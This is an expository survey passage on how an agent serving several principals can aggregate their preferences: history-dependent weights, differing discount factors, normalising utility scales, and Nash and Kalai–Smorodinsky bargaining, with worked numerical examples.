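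A robot that adds up the children's utilities with equal weights has a different problem. If the treat is worth the same to both children and they care about nothing else, a toss scores the same as giving the treat to either child, as in Diamond's kidney case. The robot therefore has no reason to make a first toss or to avoid a second. If the family wants exactly one toss, it has to specify that separately, and the robot has to remember the toss even though neither child's utility refers to it.

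Machina thinks the mother is right to take Benjamin's lost chance into account. Hammond could instead treat getting the treat after a fair toss and getting it outright as different consequences. The mother would then satisfy Hammond's first three conditions, because her choice after the toss would no longer be the same as her choice before it.

Hayashi agrees that the past should count, but thinks the mother needs a better reason than having already made a plan. Hayashi's example is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each starts the summer with two units of food. The ant saves one for the winter, and the grasshopper eats both. Sharing the ant's remaining unit equally would leave the grasshopper with 2.5 units over the year and the ant with 1.5. Hayashi writes that refusing to share because they had agreed on a plan amounts to saying "Grasshopper, you should die. Why? Because we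 decided that before."

Hayashi's alternative is for the group to judge afresh at each date, using a formula of the same kind but with weights that reflect the past. The version for chance events multiplies a person's weight by exp(−λ × *m*), where *m* is the utility they would have had in the events that didn't happen, multiplied by the probability of those events. If λ is 2, Benjamin's missed half chance of the treat reduces his weight to 0.27 and raises Abigail's to 0.73. λ also falls by half, to 1, because the result of the toss had a probability of 1/2. Giving Abigail the treat then scores −0.54 and tossing again scores −0.61. The mother can therefore refuse to toss again because of how she now weighs the children's interests, not only because of her earlier decision.

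The past may count for different reasons in the two stories, because Benjamin lost through bad luck and the grasshopper chose to eat its food. Miyagishima, in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, emphasises responsibility for past choices. Even if everyone has the same preferences, the Pareto condition and time consistency conflict with a rule that society must always reduce inequality regardless of the past. Miyagishima replaces that rule with one that takes the past into account, which leads to criteria that prioritise the worst-off but depend on history.

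A laboratory experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) bears on whether people share the mother's view. Subjects most often chose the option that was fair as judged beforehand, then switched to the one that was fair as judged afterwards. To find out whether this was time inconsistency or a concern for more than consequences, the experimenters looked at whether subjects wanted to commit themselves in advance and at what they planned to do in each case. The results strongly supported the second explanation. This is evidence that many people reject consequentialism without being inconsistent, but the subjects tended to revise their choices, while the mother refuses to.

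### Whether the theory excludes anything

If utility can depend on the whole history in any way, we can find a utility function that makes almost any behaviour optimal. For a policy that never randomises, we can assign 1 to every history in which the agent always did what the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The policy is then certain to score 1, the maximum. For a policy that does randomise, we can assign the same number to every history, which makes all policies optimal. So we learn nothing about an agent from the mere fact that it maximises some utility function over histories.

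The weighted-sum theorem says more than this, because the merged utility function must be a weighted sum of the principals' own functions. Suppose the robot always gives the second turn at the telescope to whoever had the first. Some function over histories makes this optimal, but no weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities does. Each of them expects only ½, so with weights of *w* and 1 − *w* the policy scores

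*w* × ½ + (1 − *w*) × ½ = ½

Giving the turn to whoever missed out scores 1 for any *w*.

This restriction depends on settling the principals' utility functions first. If we could decide afterwards that Alice likes to see the same person have both turns, we could defend the robot after all. We can check a proposed utility function against Alice's choices between lotteries over histories, because a function that predicts those choices wrongly isn't hers. Hammond concedes that consequentialism is similarly a tautology until someone specifies what counts as a consequence, and would rather debate which consequences are ethically relevant than whether to judge actions by their consequences at all.

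Time consistency is also easy to satisfy on its own. We can take any initial ranking of whole histories and define each later ranking as the one it implies for the remaining options. Hayashi gives the example of someone with a cake to eat over many days, who wants a double portion on the first day and equal portions from then on. On every later day they still want equal portions, so they never depart from their plan, but they have no reason to treat only the first day as special.

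The mother's preference for a toss raises the same question of whose utility function is involved. If the children care about having a fair chance, this belongs in their utility functions, and a weighted sum can favour the toss. But Benjamin, who would happily toss again after losing, seems to care only about the treat. If Abigail does too, the preference for a single fair toss is the mother's own. A robot could respect that preference by counting her as a third principal, but couldn't derive it from the children's utilities by changing their weights.

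## Goals with different discount rates

Many people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. The usual model multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* for each step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9 per day, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. A principal who discounts this way has a utility that is additive over time, so their past never affects what they want next. But if an agent serves two such principals with different discount factors, its best choice can depend on how long it has been running.

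Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. A day of play pays 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the person cares mostly about today's fun. A day of work pays 0.3, with a factor of 0.9, because the benefits of work come late anyway. If the two goals have equal weights, four simple plans are worth:

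| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But if the person adds up the values again tomorrow with equal weights, play will be worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so they will play again. This repeats every day, so the person always plays, which is the worst of the four plans, even though each day they intend to start work the next day.

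Tossing a coin every morning doesn't help. If the person plays with the same probability each day, the expected total is an average of 1.00 and 3.00, so it can't exceed 3.00. To get 3.20, they have to treat the first day differently from the rest.

### Why one discount factor isn't enough

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem concerns rankings of *prospects*, each of which consists of a current state and a policy to follow from then on. It has five conditions:

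- The group and each of its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group and each member are dynamically consistent, so they rank plans for tomorrow the same way today as they will tomorrow.
- The group satisfies Pareto indifference.
- Every member's preferences can make a difference to the group's, so no weight is zero.
- The group has a ranking for any preferences its members might have, including ones with different discount factors.

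No group preference can meet all five if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The "members" can be several people or one person's goals.

The first two conditions imply that a prospect's value is the current reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. This holds for the group as well as its members, so the group has its own discount factor γ. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is also a weighted sum of the members' values, with the same weights in every state.

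Now compare two plans that start with the same action today and differ only from tomorrow on. Let D¹ be how much better the first plan is for member 1, as judged tomorrow, and define D² in the same way. Today's rewards cancel out, and we can calculate the group's preference between the plans in two ways. If we discount each member's difference and then add them up, we get

w¹γ¹D¹ + w²γ²D²

If we add up tomorrow's differences first and then apply the group's discount factor, we get

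γ × (w¹D¹ + w²D²)

The results must be equal for every pair of plans. If only member 1 cares which plan the group follows, D² is zero and γ must equal γ¹. If only member 2 cares, γ must equal γ². So the group's discount factor would have to equal both members', which is impossible if theirs differ. In the example, the group would need a single number that gives 0.25 when multiplied by 0.5 and 0.27 when multiplied by 0.3.

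If the members have equal discount factors, fixed weights work. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that everyone ought to have, which would remove the conflict, but leaves the question open. An agent that used it would sometimes have to override its principals' own time preferences.

### Shrinking the weights

The theorem also assumes, less visibly, that the group's ranking of prospects doesn't depend on how it reached the current state. Zuber's theorem states this assumption openly, as history independence. Pitis drops it and lets the weights change. If tomorrow's weights are v¹ and v², the two calculations agree when

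w¹γ¹ = γv¹ and w²γ² = γv²

The ratio of v¹ to v² must therefore equal the ratio of w¹γ¹ to w²γ². The agent can achieve this by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor at every step.

In the example, the weights after the first day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, and working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, so the person starts working as planned. These values are the totals from the table, 3.18 and 3.20, minus the 0.50 already gained from the first day of play.

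The agent is therefore carrying out the plan that was best at the start. A discounted sum of rewards is a utility function on whole histories, so a Pareto-optimal policy still maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights if we count rewards from the first day. A reward *n* days in counts for w × γ*ⁿ*, and the shrinking weights describe the same weighting as seen from day *n*. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, had already derived this formula for groups of people and shown that shrinking weights on future utility are equivalent to constant weights on lifetime utility.

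To follow the rule, the agent needs one extra number per goal as part of its state. The number starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by γ*ⁱ*/γ at each step. The goal's current weight is its starting weight times this number. If the discount factors are constant, the numbers depend only on the time step, so the agent needs only a clock. But Pitis allows a discount factor to depend on the state and the action, in which case the agent needs a record of what has happened.

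The group's own factor γ remains undetermined, because it scales all the weights equally and doesn't affect the agent's choices. We could set it to the highest individual factor, or choose it so that the weights always add up to 1. Pitis regards this choice as an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

### Survival as evidence

People may discount the future because they aren't sure it will arrive. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them all first. If the crows are equally likely to arrive at any moment, the bird should discount the berries at a constant rate, equal to the risk of losing them.

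Suppose Alice and Bob each value a reward the same whenever it comes, but they disagree about how long their robot will last. Each day the robot is running, Alice thinks it has a 0.9 probability of running the next day, and Bob thinks the probability is 0.5. Bob's expected total is the first day's reward, plus 0.5 times the second day's, plus 0.25 times the third day's, and so on, which is the same as if he used a discount factor of 0.5.

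If the robot is still running after *n* days, it has observed something to which Alice gave a probability of 0.9*ⁿ* and Bob gave 0.5*ⁿ*. Critch and Russell's rule multiplies each principal's weight by the probability they gave to the observations, so the new weights are w¹ × 0.9*ⁿ* and w² × 0.5*ⁿ*. These are the same as Pitis's shrinking weights. With equal starting weights, the probability that the hidden coin landed on Bob's side falls after one day to

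0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

When Alice and Bob bet on the colour of a cake, either of them could gain weight in the robot's objective. Here, only Alice can gain weight that affects a later decision, because if the robot had stopped, the evidence would have favoured Bob but there would have been nothing left to decide.

The two rules have the same formula but can have different justifications. If Bob is simply impatient, the robot's survival doesn't show that he was wrong, and his goal loses weight only because he cared less about later days from the start. Pitis also allows discount factors above 1, which can't be probabilities.

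The parallel helps explain what goes wrong for the procrastinator. The biologist Peter Sozou studied a decision-maker who faces a constant risk of losing a payoff but doesn't know how large the risk is. Such a person plans to be more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that this person won't abandon the plan later, because the longer the payoff survives, the lower the risk appears and the more willing the person becomes to wait. But the procrastinator returns to the original weights each morning instead of updating them.

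Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, applies similar mathematics to projects whose effects last for centuries. He argues that when the right interest rate is uncertain, we should average the discount factors instead of the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year. At 1%, €100 a century from now is worth €36.80 today, and at 7% it is worth 9 cents, so the average is about €18.40, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give about €1.80. At any future date, the weight on each possible rate is proportional to its probability times its discount factor up to that date, so the lowest rate eventually gets nearly all the weight.

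Disagreement about the discount rate has the same effect. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, surveyed 2,160 economists and found that even if each believes in a constant rate, their differing opinions make society's effective rate decline significantly over time.

### Groups that start afresh each day

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, argue that groups whose members discount differently can't avoid inconsistency. In their example, Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They choose the option with the higher total discounted utility, and each option benefits both equally. If they can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Economists call this pattern *present bias*.

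Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum is present-biased if at least two members with positive weights have different discount factors but the same utility for each day's consumption. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor for a delay of *t* steps is 1/(1 + *t*), the formula for *hyperbolic discounting*, a model of human impatience. A person with several competing motives could therefore look inconsistent even if each motive were consistent.

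Jackson and Yariv's main theorem also covers groups that don't use a weighted sum. If a group respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent in their sense, it must have a dictator. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had shown that such a group must discount everything by a single constant factor. Suppose one member cares only about today, another cares equally about every day, and the group uses a factor of 0.5. If they are offered 1 more unit of utility today, 6 fewer tomorrow and 6 more the day after, each member gains 1 unit by their own reckoning, but the group calculates a change of 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and refuses. Jackson and Yariv extend this argument to show that the group's factor must be that of one of its members. They compare the result to Mongin's theorem about beliefs, with dates in place of states of the world and discount factors in place of probabilities.

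Millner and Heal reply that this definition combines two properties, neither of which is time consistency in the usual sense of sticking to a plan:

- *Time invariance*: the group ranks possible futures in the same way at every date.
- *Stationarity*: on any given date, putting the same extra day in front of two futures doesn't change how the group ranks them.

Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's proof rules out stationarity, so the group must also give up either time consistency or time invariance. It can keep time invariance by using equal weights every day, or time consistency by using shrinking weights. If Constantine and Patience use shrinking weights, their weights tomorrow will be 0.5 and 0.8. The totals will still be 13 for taking the 10 and 13.35 for waiting, so they will wait as planned.

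Jackson and Yariv also ran experiments in which subjects chose payments for other people. Tokens of three colours stood for three dates, and each recipient had exchange rates that mimicked a discount factor. Three quarters of the subjects were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made only one-off choices. For example, they chose between 105 tokens at the first date and 160 at the second, and then between 105 at the second and 160 at the third. Subjects who switched between the smaller and larger payment violated stationarity, but a test of time consistency would have had to let them reconsider a plan after its first payment. Millner and Heal also cite household spending data that fit a model with shifting weights much better than one with a single discount factor.

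The weights also shift when people divide goods among themselves. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study a group that shares out a cake at every moment and can commit to its plan at the start. The group's discount rate is an average of its members' rates, weighted toward members who are more tolerant of changes in their consumption. If people become more tolerant as they consume more, which is the usual assumption, the group's rate falls over time.

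Suppose a new cake arrives every day, Alice's discount factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5, and their utilities are the logarithms of their shares. Each person's share then equals their current weight. With equal starting weights, Bob gets half of the first cake, 36% of the second and 24% of the third. The group's discount factor from one day to the next is the average of their factors, weighted by their shares, so it rises from 0.70 to 0.76 and then 0.81 as more of the cake goes to Alice.

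Later papers also study consistent plans. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) models joint saving decisions with weights that vary over time and are part of the state. In *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), by contrast, a planner sets dividends for shareholders with different discount rates and is time-inconsistent even when using a plain weighted average.

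### A hotel that needs renovating

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give an example in which an agent has to decide when to invest. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In any year, they can renovate it instead, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their discounted totals, in millions of dollars, are:

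| Renovate | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to renovate now and Bob never wants to, but the sum of their utilities is highest if they wait two years. An agent that gave their utilities equal weight every year would always want to wait two more years, so it would never renovate.

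Shrinking weights solve this problem. In any year, renovating now rather than a year later raises Alice's utility by 0.67 and lowers Bob's by 1.67. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. Her weighted gain first exceeds his weighted loss in the third year, because 4 × 0.67 is more than 1.67.

A policy that ignores the date does worse. If the agent renovates with a probability of 1/4 each year until it has done so, the expected sum is 13.67. Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best policy of this memoryless kind is NP-hard in general, even with only two principals who receive identical rewards, so there is probably no efficient method. However, an efficient algorithm can find the best policy overall unless some of the discount factors are extremely close together. That policy never needs to randomise, and it needs to remember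 only the current state and the number of steps so far.

The algorithm works because the best policy eventually becomes simple. After a certain number of steps, the agent only has to do what is best for the most patient principal, using the next most patient to break ties, and so on. The algorithm finds this long-run policy first, then works backwards through the earlier steps.

### Whether the first day should decide

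An impatient principal may find this long-run policy hard to accept. In the work and play example, the ratio of play's weight to work's falls by a factor of 1.8 every day. After ten days, a day of play would have to yield more than 107, instead of 0.5, to be worth a day off work. The agent still has play as a goal, but play has almost no influence on what it does.

The agent follows only the person's preferences on day one, even though the preferences on day ten, which put equal weights on that day's work and play, are just as real. Pitis calls this a *first-period dictatorship* and notes that it follows from dynamic consistency almost by definition. Pitis also argues that people today shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

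We could instead treat each day's decision-maker as a separate generation and give every generation a positive weight. But with infinitely many generations, the weights must shrink towards zero to have a finite total. If utilities are bounded, a finite number of early generations then effectively decides everything, which is hardly better.

Another option is to choose the policy with the best long-run average, which ignores any finite number of early days. If the policy must be the same every day, the best one is to work every day. This is worth 3.00 to every generation, but it isn't Pareto-optimal, because playing on the first day would give the first generation 3.20 and leave all the others with 3.00. Playing on the first three days would also be better than always working, giving the first three generations 3.06, 3.18 and 3.20. The first generation prefers one day of play and the third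 prefers three, so the Pareto condition doesn't rank these two policies.

Millner and Heal think the answer depends on whether the same people are present throughout. In one example, the 60-year-old twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. If the planner returns ten years later and again weights the twins equally, considering only the future, she will give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, which favours keeping to the original plan. Hayashi's fable of the ant and the grasshopper suggests revising the plan instead, perhaps because the grasshopper will starve while Ada will only have to give up luxuries.

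Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much future citizens matter. Later citizens weren't there to agree to the first plan, and each generation will probably apply its own weights. Millner and Heal predict this without defending it.

### Discounting the past

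Pitis proposes two compromises that give the first day's planner most of what it wants without giving it permanent control. Both rely on that planner giving little weight to the distant future. To that planner, one day of play followed by 30 days of work is already worth about 3.09, which is more than working for ever, whatever happens afterwards.

The simpler compromise is to follow a plan for a fixed number of days, then reset the weights and make a new plan. In the example, the person would play on the first day of every period. The other is *historical discounting*, which gradually forgets old preferences. At each step, the agent updates the extra number *y* that it keeps for each goal by the rule

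new *y* = η × (*y* × γ*ⁱ*/γ) + (1 − η) × the goal's current starting weight

where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 1, this is the original rule with shrinking weights, and if η is 0, the agent starts afresh every day. With η = 0.95 and a group factor of 0.9, the number for work stays at 1, while the number for play falls to 0.58 after one day and then levels off at about 0.11. The agent still plays once and then works, but a day of play that paid more than about 2.8 would now always be worth taking.

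To show what happens when preferences change, Pitis supposes that over the first ten days the person gradually loses the taste for constant play and comes to value an occasional day off instead. This new goal pays 0.5 for a day of play after a long enough break, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the best plan for several values of η and its value to the first day's planner:

| η | What the agent does before playing every ten days | Value on the first day |
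|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, then works for 14 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, then works for 23 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, then works for 50 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.95, the first day's planner loses only about 1% of the maximum value, and the agent still adopts the new preferences after 24 days. However, the agent is no longer fully dynamically consistent, because it will eventually depart from the plan that was best on the first day.

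Historical discounting also makes the group's discount factor γ matter. The agent now adds a fixed amount to each number at every step, so how quickly it forgets the old numbers depends on their size. In the original example with η = 0.95, play's weight settles at 11% of work's if γ is 0.9, and at 28% if γ is 1. An agent that uses historical discounting must therefore answer the ethical question that Pitis leaves open.

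## How to set the weights

The weights may change with the evidence, past utilities or the date, but the agent still needs initial weights, and Pareto optimality hardly restricts them. For example, a robot that puts all its weight on Alice and considers Bob only to break ties follows a Pareto-optimal policy. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* points out that the theorem doesn't specify how to pick the weights, except that they shouldn't be negative.

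Equal weights mean nothing until the units of each utility function are fixed, and members could sway the result by multiplying their reported utilities by a large number. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* raises this objection to the plain sum, and notes that bargaining theorists have therefore insisted on rules whose results don't change when someone rescales a utility function.

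### Scaling from 0 to 1

One such rule sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds up the results. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The weight on a person's original utility function is

w*ⁱ* = 1 / [U*ⁱ*(best option) − U*ⁱ*(worst option)]

If Alice doubles all her utilities, her weight halves, so her weighted utilities stay the same. In the cake example, half a cake is worth 2/3 to each person. The total is 1 if either person gets the whole cake and 4/3 if each gets half, so the robot halves it.

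*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a fairly simple argument for counting everyone's range the same. If a group satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, follows unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike, then by Harsanyi's theorem it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose one option is best for Alice and worst for Bob, and another is the reverse. If Alice and Bob swapped preferences, the group's ranking would stay the same, because the group treats them alike. But the swap has the same effect as exchanging the labels on the two options, so the group can't prefer either one. Alice's weight times her range must therefore equal Bob's weight times his.

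Giving the whole cake to Alice and giving it to Bob are two such options. Many problems have no such options, so the proof adds imaginary ones and uses a further axiom to ensure that they don't change the ranking of the original options.

Karni and Weymark (2024) reach the same rule by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's. The new axiom applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else has a preference.

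### Which options to include

Suppose the robot can also buy a concert ticket that is worth 75 to Alice and 0 to Bob. Alice's best option is now 75 instead of 30, which shrinks the scaled value of everything else she might get:

| Option | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Scaled total without the ticket | Scaled total with the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the whole cake | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
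| Each gets half | 20 | 20 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| Bob gets the whole cake | 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alice gets the ticket | 75 | 0 | – | 1.00 |

Alice's share of the weight has fallen from 1/2 to 2/7. When her weight is below 1/3, the robot ranks giving Bob the whole cake above halving it, so its ranking of these two options has reversed, although neither option has changed.

Neither Alice nor Bob has reason to regret this if the ticket is really available. A 30% chance of the ticket for Alice and a 70% chance of the whole cake for Bob gives them expected utilities of 22.5 and 21, and both prefer this to halving the cake. But a new option can also change the result when nobody would choose it. Suppose the robot can't buy the ticket but could burn down Alice's shed, which is worth −60 to her and 0 to Bob. Her range is now 90, so halving the cake scores 0.89 + 0.67 = 1.56, while giving it all to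 Bob scores 0.67 + 1 = 1.67 and becomes the robot's choice.

Peitler and Schlag develop two versions of the rule that handle new options differently. They start from a conflict between the three requirements on the group and two of Arrow's conditions. One condition is that preferences about unavailable options don't matter, and the other is that removing an option doesn't change how the group ranks the rest. They keep one condition in full and weaken the other so that it applies only to *comparable* options. An option is comparable to a set of others if, for each person, some lottery over that set is exactly as good as the option. The lottery can be different for each person.

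| | Menu-based rule | Setting-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 stand for | A person's worst and best available options | A person's worst and best options among all that could ever arise |
| Preferences about unavailable options | Never matter | Don't matter for comparable options |
| Removing an available option | Doesn't matter if the option is comparable to those that remain | Never matters |

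They prove that each version is the only rule that meets its conditions if there are at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for *n* people. The ticket is not comparable to the cake options, because no lottery over them is worth 75 to Alice. The menu-based rule can therefore change its ranking when the ticket becomes available. The setting-based rule never changes its ranking, but if the robot might one day offer concert tickets, Alice loses her half of the cake to Bob even on days when there are no tickets.

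An example in Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021) shows a weakness of the menu-based rule. Four kindergarten children would get 1,001 toys each under plan *x* and 1,000 each under plan *y*. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which only *y* would cure. If *x* and *y* are the only options on the scale, each child's favourite counts as 1 and the other as 0, so *x* wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag add options in which one of the other children dies instead. Losing one toy is then a tiny part of the range for each of those four children, and *y* scores nearly 5 against 4 for *x*.

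Peitler and Schlag also apply the setting-based rule to a monopolist that can either charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Switching from separate prices to a single price lowers the students' *consumer surplus*, the value they get beyond what they pay, from $10,000 to $2,500. It raises the adults' surplus from $61,250 to $80,000, so the single price gives the larger total in dollars. But as a fraction of what each group would gain if the product were sold at cost, which is zero here, the students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while the adults' rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, the rule ranks separate prices higher.

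They recommend the setting-based rule for governments, which often vote on one measure at a time and need their decisions to be consistent. For bargaining, they recommend the menu-based rule, with a menu that excludes any option worse for someone than no agreement, such as burning down the shed. They warn that a planner who could choose the context freely for each problem could justify almost any decision.

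Rescaling for each menu separately can also produce cycles in the group's choices. With only two options, everyone who has a preference counts equally, so the rule amounts to a majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three films in the order A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carol ranks them C, A, B. The group then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every rule in the family they study has this problem if it rescales for each decision separately. They prefer to fix the scale once, across all the decisions an agent might face.

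### Equal variance

The 0–1 scale depends only on a person's best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to this mainly because of its effect on moral theories. They consider someone who is unsure which theory is right and chooses the option with the highest expected *choice-worthiness*, meaning the strength of the reasons for it. This person weights each theory by their credence in it, but still needs a common scale for the theories.

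In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. On the 0–1 scale, a lie is as bad under absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. So Sophie must not lie, and this would still be true if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

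The absolutist theory has this much power because it puts nearly every option at either the top or bottom of its scale, whereas utilitarianism puts most ordinary options close together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead divide each theory's values by their standard deviation, so that every theory has the same variance. Suppose there are 1,000 options. One theory puts half of them at 0 and half at 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Another puts one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 998 at 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.022. Equalising the variances makes the second theory's values about 22 times larger relative to the first's.

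One defense of giving every theory the same variance is that it gives them "equal say". A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision, so we could measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If we treat a theory's values for *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. This argument depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest difference in any one coordinate, we get the rule that puts every theory on a 0–1 scale, and if we add up the differences, we get a rule based on the average distance from the median.

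The other argument for equal variance uses voting power. We slightly increase our credence in one theory, with no idea what the others will favour, and calculate the expected gain according to that theory's own utility function. Under some assumptions about this ignorance, the gain is the same for every theory only if they all have the same variance. If we consider only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change matters, we get a different rule, which equalises the average difference in utility between two randomly chosen options. Equal variance is the only rule that both arguments can support.

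In the original cake problem, equal variance leads to the same choice as the 0–1 scale, because Alice's and Bob's utilities mirror each other. But equal variance still has the problem with new options. With the ticket added and all four options counted equally, halving the cake scores 2.27, giving it all to Bob scores 2.31 and buying the ticket scores 2.73.

Weights based on standard deviation also depend on how we count options. Suppose we split giving Alice the whole cake into two options, one with the cake on a plate and one with it in a box. Alice's standard deviation falls slightly and Bob's rises, so her share of the weight goes up from 0.50 to 0.51. The 0–1 scale doesn't have this problem. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes "cloning indifference" among the properties it uses to compare such rules. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with the counting problem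 by giving each option the agent's prior probability of facing it. Few agents could work out these probabilities, but the proposal is meant as a standard for what is correct, not a procedure for everyday use.

### Bargaining from a disagreement point

Alice and Bob could instead start from what each of them will get if they can't agree. These utilities, d¹ for Alice and d² for Bob, are the *disagreement point*. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the achievable point with the highest product of gains,

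(U¹ − d¹) × (U² − d²)

among the points that leave nobody worse off than d. Rescaling Alice's utility function multiplies every product by the same number, and shifting it changes U¹ and d¹ equally, so neither affects the result.

The Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum, in which each party's weight is proportional to one over their gain. To prove this, suppose Alice gains g¹ and Bob gains g² at the Nash point, and some other policy would give them gains of x¹ and x². The agent could mix in a small probability ε of the other policy. Alice's gain would then change by a fraction ε(x¹ − g¹)/g¹, and Bob's by ε(x² − g²)/g². For very small ε, these two fractions add up to the proportional change in the product, and this can't be positive because the product is already as high as possible. So

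x¹/g¹ + x²/g² ≤ 2

The Nash point itself scores exactly 2, so no policy has a higher sum with these weights.

If neither gets any cake without an agreement, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and they halve the cake with equal weights. Suppose instead that, without an agreement, Alice's mother will toss a coin, giving Alice the whole cake if it lands heads and throwing it away if it lands tails. The disagreement point is then (15, 0). Halving the cake makes the product of their gains 5 × 20 = 100. A lottery with a 1/4 chance that Alice gets the whole cake and a 3/4 chance that they halve it gives (22.5, 15), and the product reaches its maximum of 7.5 × 15 = 112.5. The weights are in the ratio 1/7.5 to 1/15, so they are 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob. Because (22.5, 15) lies on a flat side of the front, these weights alone don't determine which lottery the robot should use.

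The main alternative is the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, from 1975. It first finds the most that each person could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. It then gives both people the same fraction of their maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With a disagreement point of (15, 0), Alice can gain at most 15 and Bob at most 22.5. Each gets 4/7 of their maximum gain, which gives (23.6, 12.9).

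Peitler and Schlag propose a third rule, which is their menu-based rule applied to bargaining. It divides each person's gain by the same maximum and adds the results. With the same disagreement point, the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, so the robot gives each of them half the cake.

| Rule | Result if disagreement gives (0, 0) | Result if disagreement gives (15, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (20, 20) | (22.5, 15) |
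| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (20, 20) | (23.6, 12.9) |
| Sum of scaled gains | (20, 20) | (20, 20) |

In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch explains how the two older rules differ. Both satisfy a weak form of Pareto optimality, treat the parties symmetrically and don't depend on how each party's utility is scaled. Among all such rules, only Nash's is *independent*, meaning that removing options other than the chosen one doesn't change the result. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is *monotonic*, meaning that Alice can't lose from new options that leave Bob's best possible result unchanged, and vice versa.

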